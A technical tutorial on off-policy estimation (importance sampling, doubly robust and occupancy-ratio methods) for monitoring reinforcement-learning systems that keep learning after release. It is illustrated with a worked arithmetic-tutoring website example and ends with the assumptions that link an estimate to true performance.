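# Off-policy estimation of policy performance for monitoring learning systems

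## Why a learning system's average reward is not enough to monitor it

Off-policy estimation is a family of statistical methods for evaluating one decision rule using records made while a different rule was in use. A hospital, shop or search company with good records of last month's decisions can use them to estimate how another rule would have done that month, without trying it on anyone. The methods took their present form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Developers use them to compare candidate systems before release, but they are also useful for monitoring a system that keeps learning while the public uses it. The people monitoring such a system usually have its average reward, which can change because of what the system has learned or because of what has happened around it, and the average doesn't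 separate the two.

### A system with two actions

Suppose a website for practising arithmetic shows the student either a worked example (action A) or a hint (action B) on each visit, and then sets a problem. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so an average reward of 0.56 means that 56% of visits ended in a correct answer.

An *episode* is a bounded run of interaction, in this case one visit to the site. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. The site acts only once per visit, so the return equals the reward. This one-step case is usually called a contextual bandit (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). In a day of medical treatment or a long conversation, a system acts many times, and the return is the sum of all the rewards, sometimes with less weight on later ones.

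A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The site's first policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B, a hint, with probability 0.2 for every student. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) distinguishes the *behaviour policy*, which generates the records, from the *target policy*, whose performance we want to estimate. When the two are the same, a plain average of the returns is enough. The *propensity* is the probability with which the behaviour policy chose the action it took. If the first policy shows a student the hint, the propensity for that visit is 0.2.

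The difficulty throughout is that each visit reveals the reward for the chosen action only, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point out in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*. Nobody learns how a student who got the hint would have done with the worked example.

### Why the policy keeps changing

Most deployed reinforcement-learning systems stop learning on release. Their developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain when performance has sagged too far, a habit that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call "train-then-fix". They argue against it for a particular class of deployment, in which the system still receives a trustworthy reward signal and the world is too complicated for the best policy to be within its reach. (An engine that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, they grant.)

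In their account, conditions can change in four ways after a system is released. The system's own actions can change them, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. They can change on their own, with the seasons, the market or the wear on a robot's joints. The people in charge can change what they want and rewrite the reward. The system can also meet situations that its training didn't cover. Rewriting the reward changes what the average measures. If the website's owners decide in week 2 that an answer counts only when the student shows the working, someone has to rescore the week 1 visits before comparing the two weeks' averages.

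Much of the argument rests on two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and updates its policy every one and a half to two hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft has let its algorithm for matching drivers to riders learn from live results since 2021, and credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues took these figures from published accounts of the two deployments and did not measure them independently.

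The obvious safety objection to a policy that keeps learning in use is that engineers can't test it at length before anyone depends on it, as they can with a frozen policy. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. That's fair, but it doesn't make learning safer than freezing the policy. They accept much of the objection when they advise practitioners to keep evaluating for as long as the policy keeps changing, monitor performance and safety constraints online, and have a fallback policy ready. Lyft's engineers alternated between policies in live operation to measure the new one's effect before rolling it out everywhere.

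In other settings, people are more closely involved. Gazi and colleagues describe health apps that learn when to send prompts to someone's phone. They picture such systems as a cycle in which the algorithm learns during a deployment, then people analyse the records and revise the algorithm before the next deployment. In both cases, someone has to interpret the performance figures.

### Splitting a fall of 0.02

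Back to the website. In week 1 students solve the problem after 50% of worked examples and 80% of hints. The first policy therefore earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. Over the weekend the learning algorithm shifts towards hints, and the updated policy shows A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. In week 2 the class reaches fractions, the problems get harder, and the success rates drop to 0.4 and 0.6. The updated policy earns 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. (These are exact averages; real ones would come with sampling noise.)

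The average reward fell from 0.56 to 0.54 after the update, but the old policy would have earned only 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 in week 2. Someone watching only the average may well conclude that the update did harm and undo it, which would mean ten fewer correct answers in every hundred visits.

| Average return | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy (A 0.8, B 0.2) | 0.56 (observed) | 0.44 (not observed) |
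| Updated policy (A 0.3, B 0.7) | 0.71 (not observed) | 0.54 (observed) |

The observed change in average reward is 0.54 − 0.56 = −0.02. The 0.44 lets us split this into (0.54 − 0.44) + (0.44 − 0.56). The update raised average reward by 0.10, and the environment lowered it by 0.12. Without the 0.44, we can't separate the two effects, because a gain of any size from the update would still leave a fall of 0.02 if the environment lowered average reward by 0.02 more than the update raised it.

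We can also split the change using the other empty cell. The updated policy would have earned 0.71 in week 1, so by this split the update raised the average reward by 0.15 and the change in the environment lowered it by 0.17. Both splits are correct. The update moves half of all visits from A to B, and B's advantage over A shrank from 0.3 to 0.2 between the weeks, so the update's effect was 0.15 under week 1 conditions and 0.10 under week 2 conditions. The 0.10 is the relevant figure for deciding which policy should have been running in week 2.

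The average reward can also rise after an update that makes the policy worse. This error is worse for an overseer, because a rising average is unlikely to prompt an investigation. Suppose the week-2 problems had been easy, with success rates of 0.7 for worked examples and 0.9 for the alternative, and a faulty update had raised the share of worked examples to 0.95. The average would have risen from 0.56 to 0.71, but the old policy would have earned 0.74 on the same problems.

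The environment's part varies in practice, but it can easily be the larger one. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) plots hourly clicks per page for two variants of the system that places advertisements on the result pages of Microsoft's search engine Bing. The swings within a day were much larger than the difference between the variants, so running one variant in the morning and the other in the evening would mostly have measured the effect of the time of day.

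### Filling the empty cells

The most direct remedy is to keep the old policy running for a random share of the week-2 visitors and measure the 0.44, which is why Dudík and colleagues call deployment the gold standard. But Bottou and colleagues say a typical controlled experiment on the advertising system takes a couple of months, and each one needs a complete implementation of the change and a share of the traffic. A team that updates its policy every two hours would produce about 700 versions in that time.

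Off-policy estimation calculates the figure from existing records. In week 2 the updated policy still showed worked examples at random on three visits in ten, so the records contain a week-2 success rate for each action, 0.4 and 0.6. Weighting those rates by the old policy's probabilities gives 0.44. The same method applied to the week-1 records gives 0.71 for the updated policy, which the owners could have calculated before releasing it. The weighting takes more care when there are many situations and many actions per episode, but the idea is the same. The method requires the behaviour policy to keep trying the actions the target policy would take. If the update had dropped worked examples altogether, the week-2 records would contain no evidence about them. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) notes that no plausible estimate would then be possible.

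Random assignment matters too. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with an old comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had a higher overall average because doctors gave it mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it also appeared in three hours of Bing's data. The second ad on a page drew more clicks when the system predicted that the top ad would be popular (7.5% against 6.2%), but fewer once the researchers compared pages with similar forecasts for the second ad. The most likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on everything.

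If the website showed hints mainly to strong students, its 80% success rate for hints would have the same flaw. The solution is to choose the action at random within each situation, using known probabilities. To be usable, the record of a visit must therefore include the situation, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action, as Dudík and colleagues set out.

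Weighting by known probabilities is much older than machine learning. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a population total from a survey in which some units are more likely than others to be sampled. A household with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten households. Agarwal and Kakade trace the basic off-policy estimator back at least to this work, with actions in place of households. Precup and colleagues applied the correction to reinforcement learning with long episodes, extending a method that Sutton and Barto had described briefly in 1998. They valued it because one stream of experience can be used to evaluate many policies at once.

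Bottou and colleagues then tried the approach on Bing, where an ad needed a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results. They multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page view, mostly between about 0.5 and 1.75, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. From these they estimated how many ads, how many clicks and how much revenue a page would have brought at other levels of the reserve. To check the estimates, they ran a second, equally large group of page views over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured values matched closely. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads per page and caused no significant change in clicks or revenue.

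For this check, they deliberately assigned page views to the groups without regard to who was looking, so the same person could see both versions. A slow reaction by users, such as learning to ignore the ads, would therefore not show up as a difference between the groups. Their estimates describe what would happen if neither users nor advertisers responded to the change.

### What it would have earned, what it earns, what it will earn

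An estimate like the 0.44 is about the past, which is easy to forget. Bottou and colleagues point out that a designer wants to know how the system *will* perform with a new model, while the records show how it *would have* performed had that model been in place when the data were collected. Agarwal and Kakade likewise warn that if conditions change over time, the answer about the past might not be a causal statement about the future. An overseer of a learning system also wants to know how the system is performing now.

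The website's records are enough to judge the update after the fact. This requires knowing what the old policy would have earned in week 2, which is 0.44 regardless of what happens in week 3.

Current performance is harder to estimate than it seems. On the Wednesday of week 3, the latest full week of records is from week 2, and those visits describe today only if today resembles them. A shorter window uses more recent visits but gives a noisier estimate. A longer window includes visits under earlier policies, which the overseer has to reweight before using them to estimate the current policy's performance. Even after reweighting, those visits still reflect the conditions of the week in which they were recorded.

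Records alone are never enough to predict future performance. Dudík and colleagues write that an offline evaluator is usually only useful "when the future behaves like the past". They assume that it does, as do Bottou and colleagues when they apply an estimate to a later period. If week 3 is like week 2, the updated policy will earn 0.54 again. If the two success rates keep falling at the same pace, to 0.3 and 0.4, it will earn 0.37. Forecasting methods use the trend in past estimates to try to choose between such paths. The comparison between policies stays valid a little longer than the estimate of their reward. At 0.3 and 0.4 the old policy would earn 0.32, so the update would still be the better choice. After one more week of the same decline, both actions would have a success rate of 0.2, and the two policies would earn the same.

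## How recorded episodes are reweighted to evaluate another policy

The 0.71 that the updated policy would have earned in week 1 came from exact success rates, which the website's owners don't have. They have only the recorded visits, which include too many worked examples and too few hints to represent the updated policy. The two basic ways to correct for this are to count some visits more than others and to use the visits to build a model of the rewards. Most methods in use combine or extend these two.

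### Importance sampling

Write b(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the target policy's probability of the same action. Let G(e) be the return of an episode e. The target policy's expected return is a sum over every episode that could happen:

Σₑ P(e|π) G(e) = Σₑ P(e|b) × [P(e|π) / P(e|b)] × G(e)

The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by the same number, but it is now an average over episodes that the behaviour policy generates, and the owners have a sample of those. The ratio in square brackets is the *importance weight*, w. With n recorded episodes, the estimate is

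importance sampling = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

The probability of an episode depends partly on the policy and partly on the environment, which determines what situation follows each action. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels. What remains is one ratio for each step t:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × ρ₃ × …, where ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

Importance sampling needs no model of the students. Its ratios use the propensities, which the log must contain, and the target policy's probabilities for the recorded actions, which anyone who has that policy can compute. The ratio for an action that the behaviour policy never takes would have a denominator of zero.

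On the website, a worked example has a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and a hint has a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. In week 1, the website shows a worked example with probability 0.8 and a hint with probability 0.2, so the weighted reward of a visit averages 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.8 = 0.71, which is the true value. An estimator with this property is *unbiased*. The estimate from a single log may be too high or too low, but the average over all possible logs equals the true value, whatever the size of the log. Precup and colleagues note that importance sampling is also *consistent*, meaning the estimate converges to the true value as the log grows.

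### Ten recorded visits

Suppose the log holds ten visits from week 1. Seven students saw a worked example, and four of them solved the problem. Three saw a hint, and two solved it. The plain average, 0.60, estimates the old policy's success rate. Importance sampling gives (4 × 0.375 + 2 × 3.5) / 10 = 0.85 for the updated policy, well above the true value of 0.71.

The estimate is high mainly because this log has three hints, while ten visits should contain two on average. Each successful hint adds 0.35 to the estimate. If the third hint had also worked, importance sampling would have given 1.20, which is more than the maximum success rate of 1.

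*Weighted importance sampling*, also called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

weighted importance sampling = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights in this log add up to 13.125, so the estimate is 8.5 / 13.125 = 0.648. It is now a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it can't fall outside their range. Precup and colleagues explain that a rare episode's large weight now appears in the denominator too, which reduces its effect on the estimate. They describe the weighted version as often faster and more stable in practice.

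The weighted estimate is somewhat biased. If the log held a single visit, its weight would cancel and the estimate would be that visit's reward, which averages 0.56, the *old* policy's success rate. With ten visits, about one log in nine contains no hints, and the estimate is then the success rate for worked examples. Over all possible ten-visit logs, the estimate averages about 0.684 instead of 0.71. The bias fades as the log grows, so this estimator is consistent too.

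The weights also show how much the log is worth. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which is about 4.6 here. Roughly speaking, the ten reweighted visits are as informative as 4.6 visits under the updated policy itself. In a long log, the effective sample size is close to the number of episodes divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.5625, so on average a recorded visit is worth about 0.39 of a visit under the updated policy.

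Effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can be badly misleading. In a log of ten worked examples, every weight is 0.375 and the formula gives an effective sample size of ten, even though the log contains no evidence about the action the updated policy would take on seven visits in ten.

### Predicting the reward

The *direct method* uses the records to fit a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each situation. It then averages the predictions as the target policy would have acted:

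direct method = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ, a)

The direct method requires a log of situations, actions and rewards, but not propensities. We used its simplest version earlier when we calculated 0.44 from the two success rates in week 2, with a two-entry table as the model.

Suppose that the owners have a reward model from an earlier class, and that it predicts a success rate of 0.6 for worked examples and 0.7 for hints. The direct method gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67. With this fixed model and the same policy for every student, the ten visits make no difference to the answer, so it has no variance. It is also 0.04 too low and would stay 0.04 too low with a million visits. (The model overrates worked examples by 0.1 and underrates hints by 0.1, and the two errors partly cancel.)

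A sufficiently flexible reward model fitted to the log would improve with more data. But Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that people usually fit the model without knowing which policy they will evaluate. The model may then be accurate for actions that policy rarely takes. In week 1 the site showed four worked examples for every hint, so a model has the least data on hints, the action the updated policy chooses most often.

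### Correcting the model with the weights

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the importance weights to correct its errors:

doubly robust = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first part is the direct method. The second part reweights the differences between recorded and predicted rewards to represent the target policy. In the ten visits, these differences total −0.2 for the seven worked examples (four successes and three failures) and −0.1 for the three hints. The correction is (0.375 × −0.2 + 3.5 × −0.1) / 10 = −0.0425, which lowers the estimate to 0.6275, further from the true value. This happens because the model's predictions for hints are too low, but by chance the three recorded hints did even worse than predicted.

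The name refers to a kind of insurance. If the propensities are right, the estimator is unbiased however bad the model is, and if the model is right, wrong propensities don't bias it. Dudík and colleagues go further and show what happens when both are wrong. Write b̂ for the propensity in the log and r* for the true expected reward. The bias is then the average, over the target policy's actions, of

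(1 − b/b̂) × (r̂ − r*)

The two errors multiply, so the resulting bias is small if both are moderate. Suppose a logging fault recorded the hint's propensity as 0.25 and the worked example's as 0.75. Importance sampling would then average 0.608, a bias of −0.10, and the direct method would still have a bias of −0.04. The doubly robust estimator, which is affected by both errors, would average 0.694, a bias of −0.016. But if the recorded propensities are far enough from the true ones, the correction can make the estimate worse than the direct method's.

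Dudík and colleagues assume that the reward model is independent of the log used for the evaluation, and suggest splitting the data to ensure this. Without a split, a table fitted to the same ten visits would predict 4/7 for worked examples and 2/3 for hints. The differences between observed and predicted rewards would then add up to zero for each action, so the correction would also be zero. The doubly robust estimate would equal the direct method's 0.638, with no independent check on the model.

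| Method | Estimate from the ten visits (truth 0.71) | Typical error with 10 visits | Typical error with 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Importance sampling | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.648 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Direct method (0.6 and 0.7) | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6275 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Ten episodes are too few to rank the estimators. The direct method came closest in this log, but another ten visits could easily put the others in a different order. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error over all logs of each size, calculated from the true success rates of 0.5 and 0.8. With ten visits, the plain average does about as well as the weighted and doubly robust estimators, even though it describes the wrong policy, because noise matters more than bias in such a small log. With 1,000 visits, most of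 the noise is gone, but the plain average is still wrong by 0.15.

The direct method does so well at ten visits only because its model happens to be close to the truth. With a model that predicted 0.5 for both actions, its estimate would be off by 0.21 at every sample size. Even with the better model, the direct method has a larger typical error than the doubly robust estimator from about 280 visits onwards, and a larger one than plain importance sampling from about 950.

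### What happens in longer episodes

Suppose a student now works through ten problems in one session. The site chooses between a worked example and a hint before each problem, and its choices don't affect later problems. The session's weight is the product of ten ratios. The mean square of this weight is 2.5625¹⁰, or about 12,200, so by the effective-sample-size measure, about 12,200 recorded sessions are equivalent to one session under the updated policy.

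The estimate is unreliable because the two policies give very different numbers of hints per session. The old policy typically gives two hints in ten problems, and a session like that has a weight of about 0.005. The updated policy gives seven or more hints in 65% of its sessions. Fewer than one recorded session in a thousand has that many, and each of those has a weight of at least 339. A log of a few hundred sessions will most likely contain none of them and give an estimate that is much too low. Occasionally a log will contain one or two and give an estimate that is much too high. The estimate is right on average over all logs, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. The effective sample size calculated from a typical log will also be too high, because the heaviest weights are missing from it.

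*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" and noted that weighted importance sampling reduces the variance but in general does not stop it from growing exponentially. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of plain importance sampling must grow exponentially with the number of steps. The rate depends on how much the two policies differ.

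Because of that dependence, reweighting whole sessions is quite practical for a system that changes a little at a time. If an update moved the share of hints only from 0.2 to 0.25, the mean squared weight would be about 1.016 per step, 1.17 over ten steps and 4.7 over a hundred. The method becomes unworkable for comparing today's policy with a much older one over long sessions.

*Per-decision importance sampling* removes part of the product. A reward can't depend on actions that come after it, so Precup and colleagues weight each reward only by the ratios up to that point. With a discount factor γ, which makes each later reward count γ times as much as the one before (γ = 1 means no discounting), the estimate is

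per-decision = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) rₜ

with the ratios and rewards of episode i inside the inner sum. The omitted ratios average 1 whatever has happened so far, so leaving them out introduces no bias. The log must now contain each reward separately, not just the total. In the ten-problem session the first reward's weight has a mean square of 2.56, while the tenth reward's still has 12,200.

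Using fewer ratios does not always reduce variance. Suppose every two-step episode earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second. The return is always 0, so plain importance sampling always gives 0. The per-decision version gives the two rewards different weights, so they no longer cancel and the estimate varies. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed small examples with no negative rewards where the per-decision version also has higher variance, including one where it is 0.27, compared with 0.23 for plain importance sampling. They also show that per-decision weighting does not increase variance when large weights tend to occur with large weighted rewards, which they expect if the target policy is close to the best one.

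For long episodes the per-decision version usually helps, but often not enough. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that its variance still grows exponentially if rewards keep arriving and the discount factor γ is close to 1. One way to avoid this is to keep γ times the largest possible ratio at or below 1. On the website the largest ratio is 3.5, so γ could be no more than 0.286. A reward three problems later would then count for about 2% of its value, which discounts the future more than most overseers would want.

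### Predicting the rest of the episode

For long episodes, the direct method models Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy afterwards. The records don't contain this return, because the behaviour policy chose the later actions. *Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates it using the fact that the return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation.

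The procedure starts from any guess for Q, such as zero everywhere. For each recorded step, with reward r and next situation s′, it computes

r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

and then fits a new Q to these numbers by ordinary regression. It repeats this until Q settles. The final estimate is the average of Q over the recorded opening situations, with actions chosen as the target policy would choose them. This needs the situation, action, reward and next situation at every step, but no propensities and no product of ratios. Precup and colleagues had already proposed a relative of this method, called tree backup, which works even if the behaviour policy is unknown and changing.

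This method has low variance, but its estimates carry the model's bias, and errors can grow during fitting because each round uses the previous round's output. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives an example with seven states and a model with one adjustable number, which can represent the correct values exactly. The method still diverges because each round multiplies the error by 2.1, making it about 1,700 times as large after ten rounds.

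The cause is a mismatch between the records and the target policy. In this example, the target policy spends 79% of its time in a state that makes up only 5% of the records, so the regression gives the least weight to the most important state. Theoretical work usually handles this by assuming *Bellman completeness*, which means that the model can represent the result of updating any function it can represent. A table with a separate entry for every state and action always satisfies this assumption, but a neural network or a linear model may not, and the assumption is hard to check.

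We can again combine the model with the weights. In reinforcement learning, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, is a standard reference for this. Let V̂(s) be the model's average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of an episode, one calculates

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

with D equal to zero after the last step, and averages D₁ over the episodes. With one step this is the doubly robust formula from before. The ratios still multiply from step to step, so the estimator doesn't escape the curse of horizon, but they now multiply only what the model failed to predict. A good model can make that small. If the rewards are very random, a large part remains however good the model is.

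### Reweighting visits to states

Importance sampling weights each recorded episode by how many times as likely the target policy was to produce its whole history as the policy that generated it. But we can estimate the target policy's average reward knowing only how often each policy is in each situation and what it does there.

Liu, Tang and colleagues give the example of a ring of states. The behaviour policy mostly steps clockwise, and the target policy mostly steps anticlockwise, with the same probabilities reversed. Over a long episode the two policies produce very different paths, and the product of ratios has very high variance. Yet both policies spend the same share of their time in every state, so the estimate only has to correct for the action at the current step, which takes a single ratio.

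In general the visits do need correcting. Let d(s|π) be the long-run share of time that a policy π spends in state s (a discounted share, if later rewards count for less). The average reward per step is then

average over recorded steps of u(s) × ρ × r, where u(s) = d(s|π) / d(s|b)

Suppose the website's student is either stuck or not at the start of each problem. A student is stuck at the next problem 40% of the time after a worked example and 20% of the time after a hint, regardless of what came before. Students are stuck on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 36% of problems under the old policy and on 26% under the updated one. So u is 0.26 / 0.36 = 0.72 for a student who is stuck and 0.74 / 0.64 = 1.16 for one who is not. No step's weight can exceed 1.16 × 3.5, or about 4.05. The mean squared weight is 2.67 at both the tenth problem and the thousandth, whereas with whole-session weights it was 12,200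 by the tenth.

The owners can calculate that 26% without running the updated policy, because the old policy's records show how often students get stuck after each action. With thousands of situations, or continuous ones, simple counting fails and they need a model of u. Nobody has a sample of the target policy's visits to fit it to, so Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition instead. Over the long run, the reweighted steps that lead into a state must add up to the reweighted time spent there. For the correct u, this means that

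E[ (u(s) ρ − u(s′)) f(s′) ] = 0

for every function f of the next state s′, where the average runs over recorded steps from s to s′. Their method looks for the u whose worst violation is smallest over a large family of such functions. Mousavi and Li (2020), in *Off-Policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related approach: treat the weights as a distribution over states and actions, and look for the one that has the properties the target policy's own long-run distribution must have.

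These methods assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov property). If a student who has been stuck three times in a row is more likely to give up, but the log records only "stuck", the balance condition describes the wrong system. Plain and per-decision importance sampling don't need this assumption because they use the whole history. These methods also assume that the analyst can estimate u well, so the difficulty becomes modelling u rather than controlling variance.

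Liu, Bacon and Brunskill separated the two issues by assuming the correct ratios were known. If the ratios are bounded, the variance of the estimated total reward grows at most with the square of the episode's length. This is much slower than exponential growth, and the bound can't be improved in general. In their example, the first action decides whether every later step earns 1 or 0. A behaviour policy that chooses at random goes each way half the time, and reweighting by state can't make a single episode informative about both branches. In short episodes, state-visit weights can even give higher variance than the alternatives. In the two-step example where the alternatives had variances of 0.23 and 0.27, state-visit weights gave 0.32, again with the correct ratios.

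When the ratios are estimated, a value model helps protect against errors in them. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the two, and its estimate is accurate if either the ratio or the value model is accurate. In van der Laan and Kallus's version, the error bound is proportional to the product of the ratio's error and the value model's error, much as in the one-step case.

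### Estimating the ratio by repeated fitting

Searching for the worst violation is awkward in practice because the family of test functions f has to be rich enough to expose every wrong u. Van der Laan and Kallus propose FORE, a method that doesn't use test functions. It estimates the *occupancy ratio*, which is the target policy's discounted share of time in each combination of state and action divided by that combination's share of the records. This ratio replaces both u and ρ, so the method needs no propensities.

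FORE starts by giving every recorded step the same weight. It then moves each weight one step forward, to the recorded next situation and an action drawn from the target policy. It mixes these weighted pairs with the target policy's opening situations and actions, in the proportions γ to 1 − γ, and fits a new weighting function to the mixture. It repeats this update with the new weights. The true occupancy ratio is the only weighting function that the update leaves unchanged.

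The procedure resembles fitted Q-evaluation but doesn't share its instability. Moving the weights forward shrinks the distance to the true ratio by a factor of at least γ, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The fitting step minimises the same divergence, so it doesn't undo this reduction. Instead of Bellman completeness, FORE requires a model that can represent or closely approximate the true ratio. FORE converges in the seven-state example, and weighting the regression by its ratio makes fitted Q-evaluation converge too.

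A more accurate occupancy ratio doesn't always give a more accurate estimate of performance. In a second constructed example, with 10,000 recorded steps, FORE recovered the ratio more accurately than two earlier methods, but one of them, minimax weight learning, estimated the policy's value more accurately (a typical error of 0.32, against 0.43 for FORE). Fitted Q-evaluation with FORE's weights reduced the error to 0.05, and a value-based method related to minimax weight learning reduced it to 0.025. Van der Laan and Kallus designed these problems to make ordinary fitted Q-evaluation fail, so the results show that the failure can happen and can be fixed, but are weaker evidence of how often it happens.

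If the records lack some of the actions that the target policy would take, the full ratio doesn't exist. A modified version of the method counts the target policy's rewards only until it first reaches a combination of state and action missing from the records. When rewards are never negative, this gives a lower limit on the true value. The method also estimates the share of the target policy's discounted time that it left out. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the counted part is 0.50 and 10% of the time is missing, the true average reward is between 0.50 and 0.60. This range is still subject to estimation error, but it is more useful to an overseer than a single figure that depends on a guess about unseen actions.

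Van der Laan and Kallus warn that when the overlap is weak, the states are high-dimensional or the target policy is nearly deterministic, estimating the ratio can be at least as hard as estimating the value function. Their finite-sample guarantees also assume independently drawn steps. Consecutive steps from one student's session are not independent, so a log of 10,000 steps from 200 sessions may hold much less information than 10,000 independent steps would.

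## The assumptions that link an estimate to true performance, and how to check them

Off-policy methods produce a number from any log, however poor. That number is close to what the target policy would have earned only if five assumptions hold:

- Support: the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take.
- Correct propensities: the log records the probabilities with which the behaviour policy actually chose.
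- No hidden causes: nothing missing from the log influences both the action and the reward.
- No interference: the actions in one episode don't affect the outcome of another.
- A valid reward: the recorded reward measures what the overseer cares about.

The importance weights can reveal missing support and wrong propensities, but they look normal when any of the other three assumptions fails. A changing environment and the dependence that learning creates between records add further difficulties.

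### Actions missing from the log

Suppose the website's old policy had shown every student a worked example. Each visit would then have a propensity of 1 and a weight of 0.3, and importance sampling would give the updated policy 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This estimate leaves out the 0.56 that hints would have contributed, which is equivalent to assuming that every hint failed. Weighted importance sampling would give 0.5, which would be correct only if hints worked as well as worked examples.

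Plain importance sampling is too low when rewards are never negative, but too high when an action missing from the log is harmful. For example, suppose a dosing policy would give 1% of patients a higher dose than any doctor has tried. Patients score 1 on the usual doses, and the high dose would score −50. The true average is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, but importance sampling gives 0.99 and the weighted version gives 1. The log contains no evidence of the danger because the doctors were careful. A reward model could do even worse. If patients improved as the dose rose, it might predict that the highest dose is the best.

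Agarwal and Kakade note that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a bias of order ε is generally unavoidable if two policies systematically disagree in a fraction ε of situations. In the dosing example, ε is only 0.01, but the rewards span 51 points, so the bias can reach about half a point.

Anyone who has both policies can check support directly by adding up the target policy's probabilities for the actions with zero propensity in each recorded situation. The average weight is a less direct check. Its expected value is the sum of b × π/b over the actions the behaviour policy takes, which is the share of the target policy's choices that the log can cover. With full support this share is 1. It falls to 0.3 if the website never shows hints, which is easy to notice, but only to 0.99 in the dosing example, which is very easy to miss in a noisy log.

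Logs from many industrial controllers lack support for any policy but the controller's own. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, report that PID controllers are the dominant way to hold a plant's temperatures and other variables at their set levels. A PID controller sets a valve by a fixed formula from the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Given the same readings, it always makes the same move, so that move has a propensity of 1 and every other move has a propensity of 0. A logged move gets a weight of zero if the target policy would have made a different one. Two such controllers will almost never choose exactly the same valve position, so nearly every weight is zero and the log is useless for reweighting. Disturbances in the plant don't help, because they change the readings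 but not how the controller responds to them. The engineers can fit a model and rely on its predictions for untried moves, or add small random variations to the controller's output, much as Bottou and colleagues did with ad reserves.

### Wrong propensities

Suppose the log says that the site showed hints with probability 0.20, but a software fault had raised the true probability to 0.25. The calculated weights are still 0.375 and 3.5, and there are now more hints in the log than these weights allow for. The expected estimate is

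0.75 × 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.84

instead of 0.71. Understating an action's propensity inflates its contribution to the estimate, and overstating it does the reverse.

The owners can detect the fault from the average weight, which is now 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 3.5 ≈ 1.16 instead of 1. Chance alone moves this average by about 0.125 in a log of 100 visits and by about 0.04 in a log of 1,000, so the fault would be hard to spot in the smaller log but clear in the larger one. Weighted importance sampling gives an estimate of about 0.73, which is close to the truth, so owners who look only at that figure may never find out that their logging is broken.

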